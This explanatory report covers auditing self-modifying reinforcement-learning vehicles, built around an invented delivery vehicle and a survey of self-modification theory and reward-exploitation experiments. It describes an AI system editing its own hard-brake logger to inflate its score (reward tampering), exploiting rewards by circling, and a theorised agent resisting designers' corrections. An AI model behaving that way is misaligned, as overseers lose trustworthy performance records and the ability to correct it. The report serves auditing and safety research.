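# Reinforcement-learning vehicles that rewrite their own code, and how to audit them after the fact

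## Learning vehicles, self-modification and the auditor's questions

A self-driving vehicle runs on software that turns data from cameras and other sensors into steering, braking and acceleration. Much of that software usually consists of neural networks, whose behaviour depends on millions of numbers called weights. A training procedure sets these weights. In reinforcement learning, the procedure lets the program try actions and adjusts it towards those that earn more reward, a number that the designers choose as a stand-in for good driving. A self-modifying system goes further and makes lasting changes to its own code, which human engineers ordinarily write.

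A vehicle that learned by reinforcement and rewrote its own code would pose an unusual problem for anyone investigating a crash. The program driving it might differ from the one the manufacturer shipped, and the changes might not have been written by a person. An after-the-fact audit examines records, code and behaviour once the conduct in question has happened, and here the auditor would have to work out what changed, when and why. As far as public documents show, no road vehicle in service in October 2026 rewrites its own source code. The evidence therefore comes from theory, learning vehicles in simulators, software agents that edit themselves, and investigations of ordinary cars. How far it applies to self-modifying vehicles is open to argument.

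### Reinforcement learning in a delivery vehicle

Take an invented delivery vehicle. Nobody has built it, and its numbers exist only to keep the arithmetic easy.

At each moment the vehicle is in some state, which includes its speed, its position, the gap to the van ahead and the colour of the traffic light. It takes an action, such as braking gently or holding its speed. The world moves on to a new state and the vehicle receives a reward. Here the reward is one point for each kilometre, minus 5 points for each hard brake that an onboard logger records. The rule that turns what the vehicle senses into an action is its policy. (Strictly speaking, the sensors never deliver the whole state. A cyclist behind a parked lorry belongs to the state and is missing from the sensor data, and an investigator who later reads the logs inherits the same gap.)

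An action that pays now can bring trouble later, so training aims at a sum of rewards over time. The usual choice is the discounted sum:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and so on. The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. Training searches for the policy with the highest average G.

The designers pick γ, and their choice can change what the vehicle learns even when the rewards stay the same. Suppose that closing up on the van ahead earns one extra point at the next step and leads to a logged hard brake, with a penalty of 5, 20 steps after that. With γ at 0.99, the penalty counts for about 4.1 now, which outweighs the point gained. With γ at 0.9, it counts for about 0.6, so the vehicle learns to tailgate.

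Over a single shift the example drops the discounting and simply adds up the points:

score = kilometres − 5 × logged hard brakes

At first the vehicle drives 100 km a shift with 4 hard brakes, and scores 80.

The scoring rule counts kilometres and ignores parcels, so a policy that took long detours on empty roads would score well and deliver late. This would be reward exploitation, which means earning a high reward in a way the designers did not intend, without changing the code that measures it. Even a vehicle whose code never changes can do this.

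### Weights, program and evaluator

Two parts of such a vehicle can change besides the weights. One is the program around the weights, the ordinary code that prepares the sensor data, runs the networks and holds fixed rules such as a minimum following distance. The other is the evaluator, the code that measures performance, records the score and selects which changes to keep. The delivery vehicle's hard-brake logger is part of the evaluator.

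Researchers differ on which part of self-editing software is deepest. In *Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026) survey programs that use a large language model to write software and that revise themselves based on experience. They divide such an agent into assets (memory, skills, tools), architecture (the surrounding code and workflow) and model parameters (the weights). They rank the weights deepest, and argue that a deeper change can influence more decisions and become harder to attribute or reverse. In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) instead rank the code around the model deepest.

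Zhou and colleagues' criterion is the more useful one for an audit, because the purpose of an audit is to attribute changes. It also seems to suit vehicles. A new following distance shows up as one altered line when someone compares two versions of the code, whereas retraining a network changes millions of numbers, hardly any of which means anything alone.

Neither scheme counts the evaluator as its own layer. Zhang and colleagues treat verification as a separate dimension, but they mention one design, the Red Queen Gödel Machine, in which the evaluators evolve along with the agents. An investigator has good reason to consider the evaluator separately, because changing it can change the score without changing the driving.

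Zhou and colleagues also give a simple rule for how a self-editing system moves from one version to the next. The system proposes a candidate, which replaces the current version only if it passes. Each accepted change to the code is an edit, and the chain of versions starting with the original program is the lineage. Much depends on who or what decides whether to accept a candidate.

In the delivery vehicle, the evaluator accepts any candidate that outscores the current version. The design is flawed because candidates may alter the evaluator's own code. Edit 19 does this by raising the logger's threshold, the deceleration at which braking counts as hard, so far that the logger records no hard brakes. The vehicle drives as before but now scores 100. This is reward tampering, which means raising the reward by changing the code or data that computes or records it.

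Edit 47 shortens the following distance. The vehicle now covers 110 km a shift with 12 hard brakes and scores 110. A crash follows edit 64.

| Version | Kilometres | Hard brakes | Logged | Score | Score with the original logger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 4 | 4 | 80 | 80 |
| After edit 19 | 100 | 4 | 0 | 100 | 80 |
| After edit 47 | 110 | 12 | 0 | 110 | 50 |

The order of the edits matters because edit 19, which did not change how the vehicle drove, removed the only obstacle to edit 47. With the original logger, edit 47 would have gained 10 points for distance and lost 40 for the eight extra hard brakes, so the evaluator would have rejected it. The edit would have raised the score only if the penalty had been below 1.25 points per brake.

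If the original logger's score roughly measures what the designers wanted, edit 19 caused no direct loss and edit 47 caused a loss of 30 points, though the recorded score rose throughout. This kind of growing gap, over successive edits, between what the designers intended and what the system's behaviour achieves is called objective drift.

If a vehicle like this keeps training its network after edit 19, the training no longer penalizes hard braking. The policy can then get rougher week by week without any further code edits. An auditor with a perfect record of the code but no record of the weights would miss this change.

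### How vehicles in service change

A vehicle's software can change in three ways, which are easy to confuse because all three are called "learning". In ordinary learning, a fixed training algorithm adjusts the weights. In a manufacturer update, people at the company decide to replace the vehicles' software with new weights, new code or both. In self-modification, the system changes its own code and keeps the change.

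*Toward architecting self-coding information systems* (Falcão, Elberzhager and Vaidhyanathan, 2026) defines a close relative of the self-modifying vehicle, an information system that generates the source code of at least one of its subsystems and uses that code while running. The paper presents such systems as a research topic. Its closest working example is an experiment in which a system wrote, compiled, deployed and tested code to convert data from an unknown format, a very different task from driving. Self-modification also doesn't necessarily improve performance. Zhang and colleagues repeat a classification by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy that includes this possibility at its lowest level, with the example of a virus that rewrites itself.

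Vehicles on the road today combine ordinary learning with manufacturer updates. The fullest account comes from the robotaxi company Waymo, whose *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes two loops. In the inner loop, the driving system, called the Driver, trains by reinforcement learning in a simulator. In the outer loop, a separate model called the Critic flags poor driving from real trips, Waymo generates better alternatives as training data, and the simulator and the Critic test the result. Waymo deploys the new version only after its safety framework has confirmed "the absence of unreasonable risk". Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) adds that the company applies twelve acceptance criteria before major changes, including safety-relevant software updates. Its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (August 2026) describes the same sequence of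 retraining, validation and safety review.

Waymo writes that without a robust Critic, the Driver risks "grading its own homework," which is also the delivery vehicle's weakness. But the Critic's independence is limited because, according to Waymo, the Driver, the Simulator and the Critic all grow out of one underlying model. A blind spot in that model could in principle affect both the driving and its evaluation. As a further check, an onboard validation layer tests each planned path against physical limits and traffic law.

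Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), follows the same broad pattern. The release notes in Tessie's *Version 2026.21.5* (2026), dated 1 August, list an upgrade to the reinforcement-learning stage of training and a complete rewrite of the compiler and runtime, the code that runs the network on the car's computer. They credit the rewrite with a 20 per cent faster reaction time. So one numbered package changed both the weights and the program around them. An earlier release in the series, v14.3, reached cars as software version 2026.2.9.6, according to S&P Global's *Tesla rolls out FSD v14.3 update with MLIR rewrite*. An auditor can use such a number to identify the package, but not to tell which part of it changed the driving.

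All of this comes from the companies and their release notes, and outsiders cannot check it against the code, though it does match what regulators have asked for. The main forum is the vehicle-rules body of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). A UNECE session report records that its experts were already discussing in 2021 whether a car might go on learning individually, rather than across a whole fleet. Individual learning makes an investigator's work harder. If a thousand vehicles run the same version, the one that crashed can be compared with the other 999, but there is no identical vehicle to compare with one that has learned or edited itself alone.

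Opinion in those meetings leaned strongly against letting a vehicle's software change itself on the road. FIA (2021), the international motoring federation, wanted no self-learning functions in operation. In the discussion recorded under UNECE's *Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the carmakers' association OICA accepted that a new version of AI software needs approval wherever the software is relevant to the vehicle's certification. Elsewhere in the forum's records, also published by UNECE, the French expert welcomed the principle of validating software and then freezing it, and the expert from the International Telecommunication Union suggested considering a general ban on online learning, meaning learning while the vehicle is in use.

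The forum settled on a milder position. UNECE's *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (2024) recommends that updates from AI functions not significantly modify certified functions unless certification resumes. The document is guidance, and its drafters removed the word "resolution" from the title during drafting. Followed literally, it could still require a self-modifying vehicle to return for certification after every significant edit, perhaps as many as 64 times for the delivery vehicle.

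In June 2026 the forum approved binding rules, the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems, as reported in UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). According to UNECE, the drafts that went to the forum in March relied on the manufacturer's safety management, a safety case (a documented argument that the system is safe enough), and monitoring and reporting once vehicles are in service. Of these, an auditor would later draw on the in-service monitoring.

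### What the auditor has to establish

After the delivery vehicle's crash, an auditor needs to know which version of its code was running, which edit caused the behaviour, what the system was optimising, and who could have known.

With today's vehicles, the version is the easiest of these to establish. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which covers driver-assistance systems, sets requirements for software identification. FIA had asked for something stronger, a way to test throughout a vehicle's life whether valid AI software is installed. International Transport Forum's *AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025) recommends that authorities require reporting of safety-relevant incident data, with metadata on the system's capabilities. These measures suit vehicles whose manufacturer issues every version. Once a vehicle edits its own code, the manufacturer's version number identifies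 only an earlier version of the software. The auditor would need a record, made at the time, of the exact code, weights and evaluator in use when the crash happened.

Finding the responsible edit is harder, partly because "responsible" can mean several things. Edit 64 is the closest in time to the crash but may have had nothing to do with it. Edit 47 put the vehicle closer to the traffic ahead. Edit 19 did not directly change how the vehicle drove, but without it the evaluator would have rejected edit 47. An auditor could test the effect of the following distance by rerunning the crash in a simulator with edit 47 undone. Undoing only edit 19 would probably not change the simulated crash, since restoring the logger does not change the following distance. To see the effect of edit 19, the auditor would have to undo it and rerun the decision to accept edit 47. Reading the code may not identify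 the responsible edit either. Falcão and colleagues predict that self-generated code will be harder to understand, though they have not measured this.

In this example, what the system was optimising can be worked out by hand. After edit 19 the penalty term is always zero, so the score is simply the distance driven, but the design documents would still describe a vehicle that loses points for braking hard. In a real system the objective is spread across the evaluator's code, the discount factor and whatever past rewards have trained into the weights. Tools that explain a single decision, for instance by giving each input a share of the responsibility for it, might show that the vehicle braked because of the van ahead, but that would not show why it was following so closely. The International Transport Forum wants authorities to guarantee enough explainability, "even more so when self-learning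 AI tools are used", but requiring explanations does not provide a way to produce them.

Who could have known depends on what records existed and who had reason to look at them. In the example, from edit 19 on, each shift's score exactly equals its kilometres, 100 for 100 km and later 110 for 110 km, which can happen only if the logger has recorded no hard brakes. A vehicle that used to brake hard four times a shift had apparently stopped doing so overnight, on the same roads and over the same distance. Anyone who compared the scores with the kilometres could have caught this 28 edits before the following distance changed and 45 before the crash.

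It may not have been anyone's job to do so. When a company reviews each release, an auditor can ask the people who approved it what they saw. Nobody approved edit 19, so the auditor would have to go back to whoever decided that the vehicle could edit the code that scored it.

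## Theory: when a reward maximiser changes its own code

Edit 19 is worth 20 points or nothing, depending on which logger counts the hard brakes. Much of the formal theory of self-modification concerns that choice. In this theory, an agent is a mathematical rule that picks the action with the highest computed value. Saying that an agent foresees something means only that its calculation includes it.

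Researchers raised the problem of self-modification well before programs could usefully edit themselves. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) traces an early warning to Orseau and Ring, who in 2011 listed self-deception, reward tampering and fatal errors among the risks. By contrast, Stephen Omohundro had argued in 2008 that a sufficiently intelligent system would protect its goals, because a future self that still has a goal is more likely to achieve it. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Everitt, Filan and colleagues worked out when Omohundro's argument holds and when it fails.

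### Three ways to value a self-modification

Everitt and colleagues model an agent that acts step by step. Each action does something in the world and also sets the policy or utility function that the agent will use from the next step on. A utility function assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each history of actions and observations (in reinforcement learning, the number is the latest reward). The agent can make any change to itself at any time. They judge its performance throughout by u₁, the utility function it started with.

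Write h for the history so far, a for the action and h′ for the history one step later. The present utility function is uₜ and the present policy is π, while uₜ₊₁ and πₜ₊₁ are the ones that the action installs. E stands for an average over what might happen next. Three kinds of agent then compute the value Q of an action in three ways:

Hedonistic: Q(h, a) = E[uₜ₊₁(h′) + γV(h′; π)]

Ignorant: Q(h, a) = E[uₜ(h′) + γVₜ(h′; π)]

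Realistic: Q(h, a) = E[uₜ(h′) + γVₜ(h′; πₜ₊₁)]

V(h′; π) is the value of following policy π from h′. Vₜ scores the whole future with the current utility function, while the hedonistic V scores each later step with the utility function in force at that step.

A hedonistic agent therefore does best by installing a utility function that always returns 1, which earns the highest possible total, 1/(1 − γ). The paper's example is a chess program that submits its moves as text. The program finds a bug that lets it reset its utility function to a constant 1 by submitting a particular string, after which it has no reason to win at chess.

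An ignorant agent judges outcomes by its current standard, but predicts them as if its current policy would keep choosing its actions, whatever new policy it installs. It therefore rates every self-modification as neutral and may make a ruinous one by accident. A realistic agent also judges by its current standard, but predicts outcomes using the policy that will actually choose its actions.

Only the realistic agent is safe. Suppose the first policy is optimal and one possible successor would act badly after some observation. The model gives every observation some chance of occurring, so installing that successor has a strictly lower value than changing nothing, as measured by today's utility function, u₁. An optimal agent therefore won't install it. The same reasoning applies to the successor's successor, and so on. Later policies may differ from the first, perhaps by running faster, but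 along the path the agent follows, each acts as well by u₁ as the first would have. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, had already argued that agents would not choose to modify their utility functions. Hibbard proved that some optimal policy does not modify itself. Everitt and colleagues prove the stronger result that every optimal policy makes only harmless changes, however it breaks ties.

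For the delivery vehicle, the three calculations give these changes in points per shift:

| Kind of agent | Edit 19 | Edit 47 |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | +20 | +10 |
| Ignorant | 0 | 0 |
| Realistic, starting with the original logger | 0 alone, −30 if edit 47 follows | −30 |

The vehicle's acceptance rule scores each candidate with the candidate's own logger, so it ranks these edits as a hedonistic agent would, even though nothing in the rule resembles a desire for a high score.

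The realistic row shows why foresight matters as much as the choice of standard. By the original logger, accepting edit 19 scores the same as rejecting it if that edit is considered alone. Accepting it scores worse only if the calculation runs far enough ahead to include a successor that uses the edited logger, accepts edit 47 and loses 30 points a shift by the original count. A system that used the original logger but looked only one edit ahead might accept edit 19 as harmless. It would then judge edit 47 by the edited logger and count it as a gain.

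"Safe" here also means safe by the standard of u₁, which may be wrong. A realistic agent whose utility function ignored parcels would keep ignoring them, and Everitt and colleagues point out that it would resist designers who tried to correct the mistake. It might also remove its exploration routine, since trying unfamiliar actions usually lowers expected utility.

### Exploiting a reward and tampering with it

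The notation in *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, separates the two failures that the delivery vehicle illustrates. The survey writes the reward as R(S; Θ), where S is the state and Θ stands for the parameters of the reward function, such as the threshold for a hard brake. It distinguishes the implemented parameters Θₜ, which the system uses at time t, from the intended parameters Θ*.

In reward exploitation, Θₜ stays as the designers left it, but it never quite matched Θ*, and the policy earns reward from the mismatch, as it would by taking long detours on empty roads. In reward tampering, the system's actions change Θₜ or the data that R reads. An auditor who has the raw sensor records could distinguish the two by scoring the same driving again with the original evaluator. The detours would score as well as before, but the driving after edit 19, which the edited logger scored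 at 100, would drop back to 80. This test is impossible if the vehicle stored only the logger's outputs and discarded the deceleration data they were based on.

Tampering itself comes in several forms. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, separate tampering with the reward function from tampering with its inputs. The survey adds a third form, influencing the people whose feedback trains a learned reward. (The vocabulary is a trap here. The survey uses "wireheading" for rewriting the reward code, whereas the 2016 paper reserves the word for corrupting evidence or reward that comes from outside, and does not count that as self-modification.)

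The safety theorem rules out edit 19 only if the edit changes the utility function, and it is not obvious that it does. If the utility function includes the threshold, edit 19 changes it and a realistic agent declines the edit, as in the table. But if the utility function is just the formula "kilometres minus 5 times logged hard brakes", and the log arrives as an observation, edit 19 leaves the formula unchanged but corrupts its input. A realistic agent would foresee 20 extra points, judge them by its unchanged formula, and make the edit. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this gap in a footnote to the chess example, where they note that their result does not stop the agent from altering the chessboard program so that it gives rewards without any wins. The theorem also assumes that observations don't depend on the agent's modifications to itself, which is false of a vehicle that can edit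 its own logger.

Hibbard proposed a remedy for this kind of self-delusion. The agent first infers a model of its environment from its interactions, then computes utility from that model instead of from raw observations. The vehicle would lose points for hard braking that it infers took place, whatever the log contained. This helps only to the extent that the inference is sound and the vehicle cannot edit the code that performs it. The 2019 paper derives design principles that together can remove the incentive for both kinds of tampering it describes. According to the survey, such designs work by cutting causal links between what the agent can influence and what it optimises.

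For the delivery vehicle, the simplest intervention would be to score every candidate with a sealed copy of the original evaluator. Neither edit would then pass, but the parcels would still be missing.

### Agents that make mistakes

All of this assumes an agent that never errs. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) keeps the model but relaxes that assumption in four ways, and bounds how much future value the agent can lose in each. The size of the error is written ε (epsilon) and measures something different in each case. The agent earns between 0 and 1 at each step, so the most it can lose is 1/(1 − γ).

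| Error | Example in the delivery vehicle | Worst-case loss at step t | Grows with time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imperfect choices | Settles for an edit slightly worse than the best | ε/γᵗ⁻¹, up to 1/(1 − γ) | Yes |
| Wrong utility function | Leaves out parcels | 2ε/(1 − γ) | No |
| Wrong beliefs | Underrates how often vans stop suddenly | 2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε)) | No |
| Impatience | Uses too low a discount factor | A fixed amount set by the used and correct factors | No |

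Discounting makes imperfect choices compound. A loss of δ at step t lowers the value measured at the first step by only γᵗ⁻¹δ. An agent whose first choice may fall short of the best by ε can therefore accept a loss of up to ε/γᵗ⁻¹ at step t, a limit that grows exponentially with t.

With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the most the agent can earn is 10. If the tolerance ε is 0.1, a policy that performs perfectly for 44 steps and earns nothing afterwards still passes, because its value at the start is only 0.097 below that of the best policy. With γ at 0.99, the policy would need to perform perfectly for 688 steps before collapsing in order to pass. An agent that cannot modify itself avoids this collapse because it applies the same nearly optimal procedure at every step, so it never falls more than ε short. A self-modifying agent can hand control to a successor that is not guaranteed to stay within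 ε at later steps.

The other three errors don't compound because the agent still optimises perfectly according to its own slightly wrong evaluation, and has no reason to install a successor that scores worse on it. They can still cause large losses. With the same γ and ε, an agent with a wrong utility function can lose 2 of the 10 points from the first step, and the compounding error takes 29 steps to exceed that loss. For wrong beliefs, the upper bound on the loss is about 9.5 points. Tětek and colleagues prove that this bound is at most twice the true worst case, so the worst-case loss is at least 4.7 points.

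These are worst cases, and according to the paper not every such agent will do so badly. The analysis also assumes that no human steps in to correct the agent. Even so, finding the evaluator intact would not rule out objective drift. The delivery vehicle drifted because an edit corrupted its evaluator, but in this model the behaviour can decay even though the utility function is unchanged. The late losses still matter, although the agent's own calculation treats them as negligible. Designers often pick a discount factor because it makes training manageable, while the people on the road care about the thousandth shift as much as the first.

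### Demanding a proof

One response to a program's fallible choices is to make the rule for accepting edits stricter. Under the strictest rule, from Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003), a program may rewrite any part of its software, but only after it has proved that the rewrite is useful.

A Gödel machine starts with an ordinary problem solver, which could be a reinforcement-learning algorithm, and a proof searcher. The searcher works from axioms that describe the hardware, the rewards and costs, whatever the designers know about the environment, the program's initial state and the utility function u. It generates candidate rewrites together with proofs until one proof ends in a statement of this form:

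u(switch to the rewrite now) > u(keep running the present code)

The machine then runs the rewrite, which may also replace the proof searcher. Keeping the present code includes continuing the search, so its value already covers any better rewrite the search might find later. A rewrite that passes is therefore better than waiting for another one. Schmidhuber calls this global optimality, and it holds for any utility function the designers can write down formally, provided the axioms are consistent.

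The machine must therefore pass up every improvement it cannot prove. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic has true statements it cannot prove, and other statements have proofs too long to find in the time available. For a vehicle, the axioms would probably be the harder problem. They can be probabilistic, so they need not predict each driver exactly. But a proof that a shorter following distance increases expected reward would need a formal description of how often traffic stops without warning, and it would be only as reliable as that description. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a recent self-editing program, drops the proof requirement and relies on benchmark tests.

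Requiring a proof might not have stopped edit 19 either. If the axioms define reward as what the logger records, there is a short proof that raising the threshold increases reward. In one of Schmidhuber's examples of a reward axiom, only external inputs can change the part of memory that signals a reward, a protection the delivery vehicle lacks.

This approach would appeal to an auditor because every accepted edit would come with a complete written reason. But the published design clears its proof storage before each new attempt and can delete individual theorems to free memory, so someone would have to copy each successful proof to a place the machine couldn't overwrite.

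### Keeping a stack of past changes

Schmidhuber had earlier tried the opposite approach, letting the learner change itself freely and then undoing any changes that did not increase its reward. *Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement* (Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering, 1997) describes and tests this method, the success-story algorithm, which needs no proofs and no model of the environment.

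Before each change to its policy, the learner saves the old values of the parts it is about to change. It puts them on a stack, a list from which the newest entry comes off first. From time to time it runs a check:

1. It finds the newest tag on the stack. A tag records a time and the total reward earned up to then.
2. It computes the average reward per unit of time since that tag, and the average since the tag below it (or since the beginning, if there is none).
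3. If the more recent average is higher, the changes stay, and the learner adds a new tag for the present moment.
4. Otherwise it restores the old values saved since the newest tag, discards those entries and the tag, and goes back to step 1.

Let R(t) be the total reward up to the present time t, and let t₁, t₂ and so on be the times of the surviving tags, oldest first. After each check, the following holds:

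R(t)/t < (R(t) − R(t₁))/(t − t₁) < (R(t) − R(t₂))/(t − t₂) < …

In words, the average reward rate since each surviving tag is higher than the rate since the tag before it. The averages run up to the present, so an early change gets credit for later changes it made possible and blame for later damage.

Suppose the delivery vehicle ran this check after shifts 10, 20 and 30, with edit 19 just after the first check and edit 47 just after the second, and ignore its other edits. With the edited logger, the vehicle's average at the second check is 90 points over its whole life and 100 since edit 19. At the third check, the averages are 96.7 over its life, 105 since edit 19 and 110 since edit 47. Each average is higher than the one before, so both edits stay and count as successes. If the reward had come from a logger that the vehicle could not edit, the average after shift 20 would have been 80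 both over its life and since edit 19, and the check would have undone edit 19. After shift 30, the average would have been 70 over its life and 50 since edit 47, and the check would have undone edit 47.

So the algorithm catches bad edits when the reward is accurate, but only after the vehicle has driven with them, which creates a problem for investigators. The vehicle with the protected logger could crash in shift 25, while edit 47 is in force. Five shifts later, the check would restore the old following distance and delete the edit's entry from the stack. An auditor who arrived in shift 31 would find the edit neither in the running code nor on the stack.

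The stack is a good record of the changes that survive. It holds the old values of everything they altered, with a time and a reward total at each tag, so an auditor could step backwards through them and rebuild earlier states of the policy. It does not record why the learner made a change, or anything about the changes it reversed. In one experiment, a learner that had to compute a series of increasingly complex functions made about 500,000 self-modifications, and the final stack held about 200 entries. An audit would need a separate append-only log of every change and reversal.

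The learner can also influence when the check takes place, because one of its instructions postpones evaluation until a chosen number of further rewards have arrived. Schmidhuber and colleagues note that this can temporarily protect the learner from having its changes undone. *Lifelong Credit Assignment with the Success-Story Algorithm* (Schmidhuber, 2011), a later summary, presents the delay as a strength, since the learner can wait until its statistics are reliable. Because the delay can have either effect, an investigator would have to treat the evaluation schedule as part of the suspect code.

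In a simulated series of maze search tasks, a learner that carried its experience from one set of goals to the next needed 873,000 steps in total with the algorithm and 1.82 million without it. Averages are harder to compare on a road. The algorithm judges each change from a single stretch of history, with no comparison vehicle, so it would credit an edit made just before the school holidays with any improvement caused by emptier streets.

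### Limits on any acceptance test

In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) study the limits of acceptance tests. They define a gate as any program that always finishes and either approves or rejects a proposed update. A gate is sound if it approves only improvements, and complete if it approves all of them. They prove that no gate can be both sound and complete for every possible program.

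The proof constructs a candidate program that runs the gate on itself, then outputs 0 if the gate approves it and 1 if the gate rejects it. Success means outputting 1, and the current program outputs 0. So if the gate approves the candidate, it accepts a program that is no better than the current one, and if it rejects the candidate, it rejects an improvement. Letting the gate flip coins doesn't help, even if it may err up to a third of the time, because a deterministic program could check every sequence of coin flips and get a reliable verdict.

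Nobody would write that candidate by accident, and the theorem doesn't establish how often ordinary gates give the wrong decision on ordinary edits. It does show that a gate is vulnerable when the proposer can predict its decision. The delivery vehicle's evaluator sits in the same code that the edits can read and change. The theorem also doesn't rule out a sound gate that gives up completeness, meaning that it rejects some good edits. A gate that rejects everything is sound, and the Gödel machine is a less extreme case. For a vehicle, rejecting a good edit seems better than accepting a bad one, since a missed improvement loses some time and a wrongly accepted edit may kill someone.

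Guarantees become possible again if the gate runs a limited number of candidates, each for a limited time, but they apply only to the score measured within those limits. Moser and colleagues construct a chain of accepted updates in which each update raises the measured score and lowers the true score. The delivery vehicle's recorded score also rose as its driving got worse, but only because an edit had changed the evaluator, whereas the constructed chain uses the same measurement in every round.

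In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (first titled "Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents"), Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) study a different kind of damage, caused by edits that raise the score now but spoil the system's ability to learn later. They sort self-modifications into five kinds by what the edit changes: the learning rule, what the system can represent, how information flows through it, the computing platform, or the procedure that selects and approves edits. The last kind covers the acceptance rule, which Zhou and colleagues do not list as a separate layer.

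Their main theorem concerns capacity, a measure of how many different patterns a family of models can fit. One standard measure, the VC dimension, is the largest number of examples the family can label in every possible way. Learning from a limited sample remains reliable, whatever the distribution of the data, if and only if the capacity of everything the system's edits could lead to has a fixed limit.

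Their example is a learner that uses a polynomial to sort points on a line into two classes and may raise the polynomial's degree whenever that improves its score. With 20 distinct points, a polynomial of degree 19 can reproduce any labelling, so a perfect score on those points is no evidence that the learner will classify the next one correctly. A vehicle could have the same problem if it added a special rule for every near miss in its records, until it handled all of them flawlessly but a new junction no better than before.

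Under the proposed safeguard, an edit must pass two gates. It must reduce the error on separate validation data by a set margin, and the edited system must stay below a capacity limit that depends on the amount of training data. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026), a position paper, argues from the theorem that a system whose capacity has outgrown its data may also stop responding properly to correction, because human feedback and runtime guardrails are learning or control signals. The paper does not test this claim experimentally. Neither gate would help if an edit could alter the validation score, because the theorem takes that score as given.

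### What real learners lack

The survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) classes the goal-preservation theorems as conditional results about idealised agents. The conditions are demanding, since the realistic agent must have an explicit utility function, choose the best action according to it, and know exactly what each self-modification will do. A driving network has trained weights, which may contain nothing that corresponds to u₁. Everitt and colleagues name the assumption that the agent knows the consequences of self-modification as the next one to relax.

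Their theorem does not cover ordinary training, such as that of the vehicle whose driving gets rougher each week as its network trains on the edited logger's scores. In their framework, standard reinforcement-learning algorithms do not count as self-modifying, because one fixed rule governs all the changes, however much the behaviour shifts.

The models also assume a clear boundary between the agent and its surroundings. Tětek and colleagues concede that for an agent embedded in the world, it may be impossible to define what counts as a self-modification. For example, a vehicle that drives closer to the traffic ahead collects different data, and training on that data changes the vehicle without any edit to its code. The same loop violates the capacity theorem's condition that examples be independent and come from a fixed distribution. After edit 47, for instance, the vehicle meets more emergencies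 than the vehicle that gathered the earlier data.

There is little theory yet about long chains of edits by the systems people now build, in which a large language model writes the changes. The survey treats it as an open question whether goals and constraints persist when such a system repeatedly revises the mechanism that improves it. It also warns that a guarantee for one version of that mechanism needs to be checked again for the next.

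The theory is easiest to apply to the acceptance rule, because it is ordinary code. An auditor can read it to see which evaluator scored each candidate, whether the candidate could alter that evaluator, and whether the comparison accounted for edits beyond the next one. The auditor will find it much harder to establish whether the component that proposed edit 19 had computed that edit 47 would follow, because the same behaviour can fit more than one objective.

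## Experiments with learning vehicles that exploit their reward

When a vehicle's code stays fixed and its designers have written down the reward, an investigator can check directly whether the reward favored the vehicle's strange driving. Researchers have done this since at least 1998, mostly with simulated vehicles. None of the vehicles in these experiments altered its evaluator, so their behavior was not reward tampering.

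### Vehicles that learned to go in circles

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a program to balance on a bicycle and then ride it to a goal. The bicycle was a computer simulation, though they call the task a real-world problem. *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"; Randløv, 1998) describes the balancing stage. At each time step the program received the bicycle's lean, how that lean was changing, and the angle and turning speed of the handlebars. It chose how hard to turn the handlebars and whether to lean into the turn. The only reward was a penalty for falling over. In the first 151 attempts the longest ride was 7 metres, and on average the program fell about 500 times before it could balance for 1,000 seconds.

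A penalty for falling doesn't identify the movement that caused the fall, so the learning algorithm spreads the penalty over recent choices, with less for older ones. Randløv reports that a choice's share typically halves about every 35 time steps. The algorithm is a form of Sarsa, a standard method that Everitt and colleagues do not count as self-modifying.

For the second stage, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded the program for driving towards the goal but did not penalize it for driving away. According to their account, quoted in Klassen's slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), the bicycle rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. It earned reward on the part of each lap that headed towards the goal and lost none on the rest.

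The obvious repair is to subtract as much reward for driving away from the goal as is added for driving closer. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) gives a general form of this repair, which Klassen explains with a small example. Four positions lie in a row, followed by the goal. Each move between positions subtracts 1 point, and the last move, into the goal, adds 100. Riding straight from the first position to the goal therefore earns 97 points.

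If the bicycle also gets a bonus of 3 points for each move towards the goal except the last, the direct ride earns 106 points. But moving one position forward and then one back earns 2 − 1 = 1 point, so without discounting, the bicycle can always increase its total by going back and forth once more before finishing.

The repair gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is higher nearer the goal. Moving from state s to state s′ then earns a bonus of

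F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

With potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 and no discounting (γ = 1), a forward move still gains 3 points but a backward move now loses 3. Going forward and back costs 2 points in total, exactly as it did before there was any bonus. The same cancellation happens on every route, and the value of taking action a in state s becomes

new Q(s, a) = old Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

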